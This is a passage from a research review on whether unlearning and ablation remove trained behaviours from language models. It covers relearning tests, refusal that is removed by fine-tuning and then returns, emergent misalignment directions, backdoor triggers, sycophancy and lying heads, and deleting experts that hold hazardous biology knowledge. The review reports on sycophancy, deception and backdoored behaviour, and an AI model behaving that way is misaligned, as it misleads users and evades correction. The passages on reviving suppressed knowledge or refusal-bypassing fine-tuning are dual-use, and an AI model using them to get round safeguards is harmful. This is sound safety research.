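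If the retraining data contain the forgotten answers, however, the model may simply be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing others that could not be guessed from them. Accuracy on the tested facts returned to 88% of its original level. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining Llama-3.2 3B on a tenth of the forgotten items brought back many of the rest. The retraining data did not supply those answers, so the model must still have stored them.

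A behaviour such as refusal is harder to test in this way because it is a general rule. A model trained to refuse some harmful requests can learn to refuse others, even if it has never refused before. The test therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. As a further control, they also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model.

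All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. When the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. An experiment with multiplication and division had the same result. Something from the earlier training had survived in the weights even though it no longer affected the outputs.

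Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found an even clearer difference in image classifiers. They made a network forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to around 50%. Further training on only the other pictures raised that accuracy to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A network that had never been trained on the 500 pictures stayed at about 50% after the same training.

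The test was uninformative for typical pictures of aeroplanes, because the control network classified them correctly without ever having seen them. Relearning can reveal a remnant only if the control cannot easily do the task. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures also recovered more readily when unlearning had left the weights close to their original values, which fits the idea that the old solution was still nearly intact.

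The same contrast appears in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compared ways of keeping hazardous biology knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Later training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly revived the knowledge in models where it had been suppressed after pretraining, but not in models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove the relevant documents.

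### Other explanations for a fast return

Even with a control, fast relearning can mislead, because a model might relearn an answer quickly just from having practised that kind of question. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by adding a third group, in which the model had first learned a wrong answer to the same question. Having once learned the right answer made learning it again faster, but having learned the wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. The equivalent control for refusal would be a model fine-tuned just as much on harmful requests but trained to do something other than refuse.

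Fast recovery is also good evidence of a hidden memory only if the rest of the model still works. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), two unlearned image classifiers relearned the forgotten material faster than networks that had never seen it, and still recognised everything else. A third recovered within four or five passes but had lost all its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. Its speed is poor evidence of a hidden memory, because it may have learned to give the same answer to everything.

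Slow relearning does not prove erasure either. *UNO* (2025) measures how readily image generators resume producing a forgotten kind of picture. The unlearned models produced a forgotten handwritten digit less readily than a model that had never seen it, but they produced forgotten faces more readily than such a model. A model that relearns more slowly than one that never saw the material may have learned to avoid that material rather than lost it.

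### Does refusal leave a remnant?

Refusal often returns quickly after fine-tuning weakens it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a little fine-tuning on harmless tasks could raise compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, and that a few safety examples restored refusal. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that models recovered from harmful fine-tuning with a single example, and that it made little difference which model had written the example.

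Guo and colleagues infer that the internal basis of refusal survives. Their best evidence comes from converting the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the weakened model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose further.

They also point out that a fixed refusal-style opening halved harmful compliance without any training. This is much weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues got an even larger effect from an apologetic opening in base models, which had received no safety training. Pretraining may also make refusal quick to learn for the first time, so one safety example could be enough even if none of the earlier safety training remained.

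All of these studies use models weakened by fine-tuning rather than ablation, and none compares them with models that never learned to refuse. A proper test would fine-tune two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one would learn to refuse. The experimenter would then ablate the same parts of both, train both on the same few refusals, and check whether the copy that had already learned to refuse learned faster.

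If refusal returned after retraining, a second ablation could show whether it relied on the same parts of the model as before. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, some models trained with their refusal direction partly removed came to depend on a new direction instead. Refusal that returns after retraining may likewise be a new mechanism with the same effect. In that case, the parts that mattered before the damage would be the wrong ones to test.

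## Do unwanted trained behaviours survive in the same way?

Developers want refusal to survive ablation, but training also leaves models with behaviours and knowledge that developers would like ablation to remove cleanly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on subjects the examples don't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, now known as emergent misalignment, in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. Other researchers then produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

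In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of these three kinds of advice. They then asked the models 168 questions on other subjects, and a judge model counted a reply as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent. The three models gave misaligned replies 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

A misaligned model of this kind gives harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from no longer refusing harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong change.

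### One direction, or one for each dataset

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on a similar "misalignment direction". They found this direction by averaging, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir report that Soligo's team could suppress misalignment in one model using a direction from another.

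Li and colleagues doubt that the direction is general. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its replies were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30%, so about 30% of the misaligned replies remained. Removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.28%. The reason for the rise is unclear, since the two directions were almost orthogonal and removing one should have left the other nearly unchanged at that layer. The comparison also didn't include a random direction as a control.

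The format of the training data seems to matter as much as its content. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

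They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful replies to questions that the original model had represented as closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the reply was −0.73.

### Reverting five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components that write the misalignment direction. In each of their three models, they picked the five attention heads that contributed most to it and replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model. This removes only what fine-tuning changed. As a control, they reverted random sets of heads from the same layers.

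| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned replies, no heads reverted | Five chosen heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies stayed coherent, and three of the five heads were the same in all three models. But between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained, and the test used only nine questions, with 16 replies to each.

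By contrast, refusal in Llama-2 7B chat largely survived when Zhou and colleagues reverted all of the model's attention weights. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but emergent misalignment seems to depend far more on changes to attention than refusal does.

### How stable is the phenomenon?

Before asking whether emergent misalignment survives an ablation, researchers need to know how stable it is without one. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the effect seemed lasting because the misalignment did not return when the risky training resumed.

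However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this superficial difference caused much of the apparent improvement. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed risky training made the model misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues didn't ablate anything, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments with directions. But it suggests a possible flaw in those experiments, because a direction calculated from good and bad replies can also capture differences in length or style. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that theirs may do so.

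Researchers also disagree about how common this kind of misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it. Haseeb and Tahir produced it in a model with 3 billion parameters. Differences in the training data may explain much of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues roughly halved the rate of misalignment just by changing the format of the examples.

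*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. An ablation that halves the overall rate might therefore remove one kind of misbehaviour and leave another untouched.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase that an attacker planted in the training data. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested backdoors in image models. Editing the weights so that no layer could write along the backdoor's direction almost always removed the behaviour. Subtracting the direction from the model's activity instead was less effective.

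*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested single attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Making one head in an important layer attend equally to all earlier tokens reduced the backdoor's success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger, so a large part of the behaviour survived. Disturbing a head this way can do more damage than silencing it, as it did with refusal, so these figures may also exaggerate how much the backdoor depends on any one head.

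Removing a backdoor can also damage other behaviours. Some backdoors make a model refuse whenever the trigger appears. When researchers compare such a model's replies with and without the trigger, they are mostly comparing refusals with ordinary answers. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a direction found this way in a Qwen model had an overlap of 0.73 with the model's general refusal directions. Deleting it could weaken the model's safety training along with the backdoor. The researchers avoided this by placing the same ordinary reply after both versions of each prompt, so that only the trigger differed.

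*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. As the title suggests, these triggers may work through components the model already uses for those languages. If so, ablating those components would probably harm the model's ordinary French or German too.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used science questions that each model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a mistaken opinion.

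In these models, a few attention heads carry the user's opinion forward several layers before the model settles on an answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of four such heads in Llama with their outputs from a prompt without the opinion, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in the other two models. Replacing ten heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

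Zeroing the heads lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. In Llama, zeroing the most effective single head raised accuracy under pressure by 44 percentage points, and zeroing any single head lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points.

A user can also express doubt without suggesting an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most important heads in Llama were the same for doubt as for a stated opinion, compared with eight of ten when the user reworded the opinion. Ablating the opinion heads would therefore probably leave much of the sycophancy triggered by doubt in place. However, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reduced such answer reversals in Gemma 3 by adjusting heads that attend to the user's disagreement.

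Most of the opinion heads already had their role before chat training. Seven of the ten in Llama were also among the ten most important in the base model, but later training more than doubled the average strength of the top ten.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a different result in Gemma 2 9B. They used personas to induce three styles of sycophancy and identified directions for each. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced between 40% and 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect they used for comparison. They conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly.

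That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The 7% is relative to the effect of wiping out an entire layer, which would disrupt almost everything the model does, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy fell by 7%. The researchers also removed the directions at only one layer and one token position, so later layers could have restored the signal. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, removed the refusal direction throughout the network.

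### When an ablation makes the behaviour worse

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, identified attention heads that signal when a statement is false, both when the model evaluates it and when a user presses the model to agree with it. Zeroing these heads in Gemma 2 2B removed the model's resistance to pressure, raising sycophancy from 28% to 81%.

Gemma's accuracy at judging facts hardly changed, from 69% to 70%, so the heads seem to matter more for resisting the user than for knowing the answer. Qwen3 8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50%, which is about what guessing would give on true-or-false questions.

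In models with 70 billion parameters, removing the heads no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. But removing the associated direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3 70B. Refusal often shows the same contrast between heads and directions.

Better training can suppress sycophancy without changing the shared heads much. Llama-3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1 70B and was about a tenth as sycophantic, but it still had these heads.

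Across seven models, 25% to 74% of the most important heads for sycophancy were also among the most important for following an instruction to lie. Pandey cites earlier work in which intervening on 12 of a model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's normal rate of false statements. These experiments cover lies the models were instructed to tell, and a model that deceives without being instructed to might rely on other parts.

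### Hazardous knowledge in removable experts

Developers can also make something fragile on purpose. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced a method called REX in October 2026. It reorganises a mixture-of-experts model so that deleting a few experts removes much of its hazardous knowledge:

1. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous texts use most heavily in comparison with general texts, and weaken the originals.
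2. Train the model on both kinds of text. General texts can use and update only the original experts, while hazardous texts can update only the copies. Both also train the router, which learns to send hazardous texts to the copies.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Use a conventional unlearning method to disrupt the hazardous knowledge that remains.

In the biology experiment on Qwen3.5-35B, the researchers kept the copies' weights fixed during the second step, so the copies learned nothing new. The knowledge became concentrated in them because the original experts lost some of it.

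The team measured hazardous biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU.

| State of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Reorganised, copies in place | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copies deleted and the rest cleaned up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The rest cleaned up, copies put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

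In the reorganised model, deleting the copies lowers the score by 18.9 points and the cleanup lowers it by 1.0, but doing both lowers it by 49.4. The pairwise interaction is 32.4 − 62.9 − 80.8 + 81.8 = −29.5, a pattern much like synthetic lethality between two genes. The knowledge was in two places, and each could largely make up for the loss of the other.

The loss of biology knowledge depended on which experts were deleted. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 78.9%. Most of the general knowledge the models lost was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline in MMLU score.

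### Does the knowledge return?

To test recovery, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. They kept the copies in place during this training and deleted them afterwards. The biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the unlearning method that had worked best on the original model, the score rose much further, from 44.1% to 78.3%.

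Someone who downloads the public model would not have the copies. When the researchers fine-tuned that version directly, its score rose to 63.0%, close to the 62.9% it had before the cleanup. Intern-S2 also returned to its earlier level (64.6%, compared with 64.3%), but Gemma 4 recovered only to 55.7%, below its earlier 70.2%. Ordinary training apparently undid the cleanup in the first two models, but not the deletion. The team did not test retraining on hazardous material, which could teach the model the missing facts again.

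### Narrow training, single directions and shared parts

| | Training behind it | Effect of removing one direction | What else may depend on the same parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | One narrow dataset | Large reduction, if the direction comes from similar data | Little found so far |
| Backdoors | Examples with a trigger | Nearly always removed in image models | Refusal or ordinary language skills |
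| Sycophancy | Pretraining, strengthened later | Small change in one study, an increase in another | Resistance to false claims |
| Hazardous biology | Broad pretraining | Not tested | Neighbouring subjects |

Narrow training seems to make a behaviour easier to remove. A few attention heads or a single direction can account for much of a backdoor or of emergent misalignment, whereas Jin and colleagues had to reorganise the model before they could remove much of its biology knowledge by deleting experts. Refusal doesn't fit this pattern well, because developers train it on many kinds of harmful request, yet removing one direction still disables it in many models.

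One effective direction is also less informative than it seems, because the result depends on how researchers found it. Li and colleagues obtained different directions from the same medical advice in two formats, and removing a direction from the wrong dataset made misalignment worse.

Shared parts mainly affect how much a removal damages other abilities. Deleting the biology experts in Qwen3.5 worked, but it also made the model worse at neighbouring subjects. With sycophancy, the damage can cancel the benefit, since the attention heads that detect a false statement also help the model avoid agreeing with it.
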